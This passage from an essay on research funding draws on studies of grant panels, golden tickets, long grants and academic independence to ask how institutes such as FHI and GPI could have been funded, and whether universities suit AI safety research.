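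These delays are a problem for researchers on short contracts. If a researcher at FHI published a highly novel paper in the first year of a three-year contract, the paper would probably have looked less successful than an ordinary one when the contract ended and the researcher was applying for other jobs. GPI's papers also took a long time to get into journals, which made the wait longer.

Novel articles were also more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. If FHI's papers followed this pattern, Oxford's philosophers would have noticed their influence later than researchers in other fields did. Slow citation may also explain part of the fall in hits after tenure, because tenured academics wrote more novel papers and the latest ones had little time to collect citations before the study ended.

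### Grant panels and risk

Many scientists believe that grant panels dislike risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 grant cycles at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, between 1980 and 2015. When one of these grants ends, the scientist can compete for a renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for four signs of risk in what each grant had produced, and compared renewals for the riskiest tenth of grants with those for the safest tenth:

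| Sign of risk | Fall in the renewal rate, in percentage points | Fall relative to the safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Results at the extremes, either triumphs or flops | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work that disrupted earlier research | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| A turn away from the scientist's earlier work | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| A topic far from what others in the field studied | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Some penalty may be sensible, since public money should not go to every risky project that fails. But the penalty was steeper for inexperienced scientists and in newer areas of research, where exploration may be most useful. When risky grants were renewed, the resulting papers were cited more in patents than papers from safer grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt conclude that the penalty may be excessive.

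They also found that panels were more likely to renew novel work. A project can be new without being risky, as GPI's theorems about the shutdown problem were, and panels may be willing to fund a new question if they can see how the applicant will answer it.

Results from other funders are mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a study of the European Research Council that found a penalty for high-risk proposals. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) reports no significant link between a proposal's novelty and its success at one foundation. But applicants with more citations did better there, and novel papers are slow to collect citations, so a panel could put unconventional researchers at a disadvantage even if it doesn't object to their ideas.

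One possible cause of the penalty is that most agencies average their reviewers' scores. *Choose Your Moments*, an experiment with biomedical researchers, starts from the observation that novel ideas seldom get high marks from everyone. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has therefore let each reviewer on one programme guarantee funding for a single proposal since 2017. The US National Science Foundation proposes to try such "golden tickets" too. James Martin did much the same when he backed FHI in 2005.

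Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, examined 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected to see which later did well. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer worked about as well as a lottery. Papers chosen for the best average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations. Citations over a couple of years may undervalue strange work, though the gap was larger in the other citation periods Wang tried. The help FHI got from one enthusiast is therefore weak evidence that lone enthusiasts usually choose well, especially since people rarely write histories of institutes that rich donors backed and that achieved nothing.

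Panel decisions also depend heavily on luck. Wang cites an Australian study of 2,705 applications, of which 620 won grants. With different reviewers, 59% of the winners would sometimes have lost, and only 9% of all the applications would have won every time. A large university department can survive a few unlucky decisions because its members apply separately, but a centre that depends on one or two grants may close after a single one.

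### Long grants for people

A funder could instead choose good people, support them for many years and let them decide what to study. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds biomedical scientists this way. It tolerates early failure, and its grants are larger, longer and less restrictive than standard NIH grants. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) found that its investigators produced more high-impact papers than leading NIH-funded scientists, but also more low-impact ones, and were more likely to change research direction.

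Haining Wang calls the comparison between Howard Hughes and NIH grants the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work. But the grants differed in the time, money and freedom they gave researchers, so the comparison can't show which of these was responsible.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham asked 4,175 American professors how they would change their research if they received a grant, and randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2m and its length from two to ten years. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. According to Myers, somebody who needs a new contract in a year or two has to perform by then, however long the grant lasts.

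Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% altered the chance of picking a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. These answers were about hypothetical grants, and people may behave differently with real ones. In the study of the European Research Council, winning a grant made early-career researchers more likely to do risky work, but had no such effect on senior ones. This is almost the reverse of what Myers and Tham found. The two results could be reconciled if a large European grant gives early-career researchers some of the security that American professors get from tenure, but neither study tested this.

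### Sandberg's advice on money

Sandberg valued long-term funding with few restrictions more than large sums, and he makes a strong case for having few restrictions. Under its European grant on human enhancement, FHI produced the required deliverables while trying to protect time for the questions that really interested its researchers. By contrast, the Martin School's broad programme on future technology let Carl Frey and Michael Osborne develop a new way to estimate which jobs computers could take over. Their estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk became famous, although Sandberg thinks people often misunderstood it. The work grew into research programmes of its own.

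Longer grants help a centre survive partly because it needs fewer renewals. Suppose a centre has one main funder, which renews its grant 80% of the time whatever the centre does. To last eighteen years on three-year grants, the centre needs five renewals, and its chance of getting them all is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With six-year grants it needs two, and the chance is 64%. With nine-year grants it needs one, and the chance is 80%. Longer grants would also let the centre make job offers further ahead, so it would lose fewer good people to permanent posts elsewhere.

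Most professors would give up little grant money for that extra time. Myers and Tham estimated that the value of a grant of size *A* that lasts *D* years is roughly proportional to *A*⁰·⁸*D*⁰·², so a 1% increase in money is worth four times as much as a 1% increase in time. To make a grant last twice as long, a typical professor would give up only about 16% of the money, because 2⁻⁰·²⁵ is 0.84.

The professors in the survey already had salaries, though, while most of FHI's researchers would lose their jobs when the money ran out, so extra time was probably worth more to FHI. Even at the rate at which the professors would trade money for time, FHI's grant of £13.3m over three years would have become £11.2m over six, or about £1.9m a year. FHI's staff at their peak probably cost around £2m a year, so the smaller grant could have paid for nearly all of them for six years, without pressure to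 hire quickly and with less strain on the Faculty's office. Myers and Tham also found that larger grants led professors towards expanding their existing projects, and smaller ones towards topics less related to their current work. This finding gives some support to Sandberg's doubts about size.

His advice is in tension with his defence of FHI's short contracts. If Myers and Tham are right, a ten-year grant to an institute will not make its staff much bolder while their own contracts last two years. FHI needed some way to extend the security of its funding to its staff, perhaps by offering a two-year trial followed by a contract for the rest of the grant.

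Long-term funding also cannot replace the host university's consent. During the freeze, a longer grant would have done little for FHI except let it wait for a more supportive Faculty. Before the first payment, a donor could ask the university to agree in writing how many posts it will fill and how quickly. Universities may refuse such terms, but the donor would find out before paying.

Funders have reasons to prefer short grants. A ten-year commitment to a weak group wastes money that could have gone to a better one, and some smaller funders raise their budgets only a year at a time. A fair compromise might be a long grant with a serious review halfway through, and funding that shrinks gradually if the review goes badly, so that nobody's job ends suddenly.

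### How far the findings apply to conceptual research

Nobody has run a large study of how funding affects the kind of work FHI and GPI did. The Australian results on interdisciplinary proposals are probably the safest to apply, because they cover the humanities and a philosopher reviewing a project on pandemics, like a chemist reviewing one on art, has to judge work outside their field. The findings on long grants for medical scientists are much less certain to apply.

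Philosophers with permanent posts depend less on grants than medical scientists do, partly because their research costs less. A medical scientist needs equipment, materials and assistants, and can do little between grants. Many American medical researchers even have to fund their own salaries from grants, a system known as "soft money" that Mike Lauer, a former NIH official, discusses in Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*. The NIH once funded 60% of applications and now funds about 10%. A philosopher with a permanent post mainly needs time to think and can carry on for years after a rejection, so security matters much more than the size of a grant. But a philosopher at a centre like GPI depends on grants as the scientist does, despite not needing a laboratory.

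Failure is also harder to recognise in conceptual work than in experiments, which can produce clear negative results from which others learn what not to try. An attempt to define a new kind of risk may look confused for three years and then become useful, or it may stay confused. A funder that tolerates failure has no simple way to tell which will happen, and the researchers may not know either. Honest critics inside a centre are therefore particularly valuable, because bad concepts take longer to correct than bad experiments.

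Finally, the usual measures miss much of this research. Counts of journal articles would leave out FHI's technical reports, and measures of novelty based on unusual citations may miss an essay with a very original argument. Patent counts are useless for judging work in population ethics. After fifteen or twenty years, historians or panels of specialists could trace which ideas other people came to rely on, but no university can wait that long to decide whether to renew a contract.

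### Can universities keep up with AI?

A newer criticism of universities is that they move too slowly for AI research. Grants and appointments can take so long that an experiment on the best current system is out of date before the university has hired someone to run it. Companies and independent institutes can recruit people and buy computing time in weeks. Companies also have the strongest models, which outsiders may not be able to examine closely.

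This is a serious objection to universities as a place for urgent experiments or advice to ministers. It matters less for questions that don't depend on a particular model. Thornley's theorems about shutdown will still follow from their assumptions when today's systems are obsolete. Academics can also put a draft online as soon as it is ready, as GPI did, so slow journals delay their careers more than the spread of their ideas. But abstract work can also become dated, as FHI's early picture of an AI takeover has.

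The strongest argument for doing AI safety research in universities rather than companies is that companies have money at stake. A company may want its products to be safe and still have reasons to prefer research that lets it release them. Its employees may find it difficult to publish evidence that it should wait, or that its main safety method will not work on more capable systems. An academic with a permanent post can publish either conclusion and keep the job. If Geoffrey Irving is right that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will work, someone without a financial stake in those plans should be checking them.

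Universities provide independence from companies only if they fund the research themselves. An academic who relies on a company for grants or access to models has something to lose, and so does a student who hopes to work there. Conceptual researchers depend less on companies than most, since they can often work without special access or expensive computers. Independence may therefore be a better reason to keep philosophers of AI in universities than to keep large experimental projects there.

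### Grants to individual academics

A funder can use these advantages without founding a centre. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, pays outside researchers, including academics, to work on AI alignment. A professor who wins such a grant already has a job, an office and a department that chose to appoint them. The grant might pay for a research assistant or free the professor from some teaching. If the funder loses interest, the assistant may have to leave, but the professor can keep working on the problem.

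Splitting a large grant into small awards at different universities also gives each host less to worry about. FHI's largest grant would have paid for 44 awards of £300,000, each enough to fund one researcher for about three years at GPI's early costs. Spread across twenty universities, the awards would have funded two or three posts at each. No department would have housed an institute larger than itself, and one hostile faculty could have stopped only a small part of the work.

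Some evidence supports spreading money widely. *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects* (2026) cites earlier findings that concentrating money on a small elite brings diminishing returns, and that highly funded researchers do not significantly outperform their peers. Lauer, however, complains that distributing many small grants wastes everyone's time. Both can be true. At a 15% success rate, making 44 awards involves about 250 failed applications as well as the 44 successful ones.

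Project grants also favour people who can say in advance what they will find. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues that competitive funding moves researchers towards work they can credibly promise, because panels have to decide what to fund before the research is done. A call for proposals on AI alignment will attract good ideas on that subject, but it doesn't help someone with an important idea about a subject that has no call.

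Grants to professors help people who are not yet professors only by employing them as assistants on someone else's project. FHI's best recruits often had unusual backgrounds, and many would have struggled to get the permanent post that makes this arrangement secure. Academics working in different places also miss the daily conversation that people valued at FHI. Workshops and visits could replace part of it, but they need a paid organiser.
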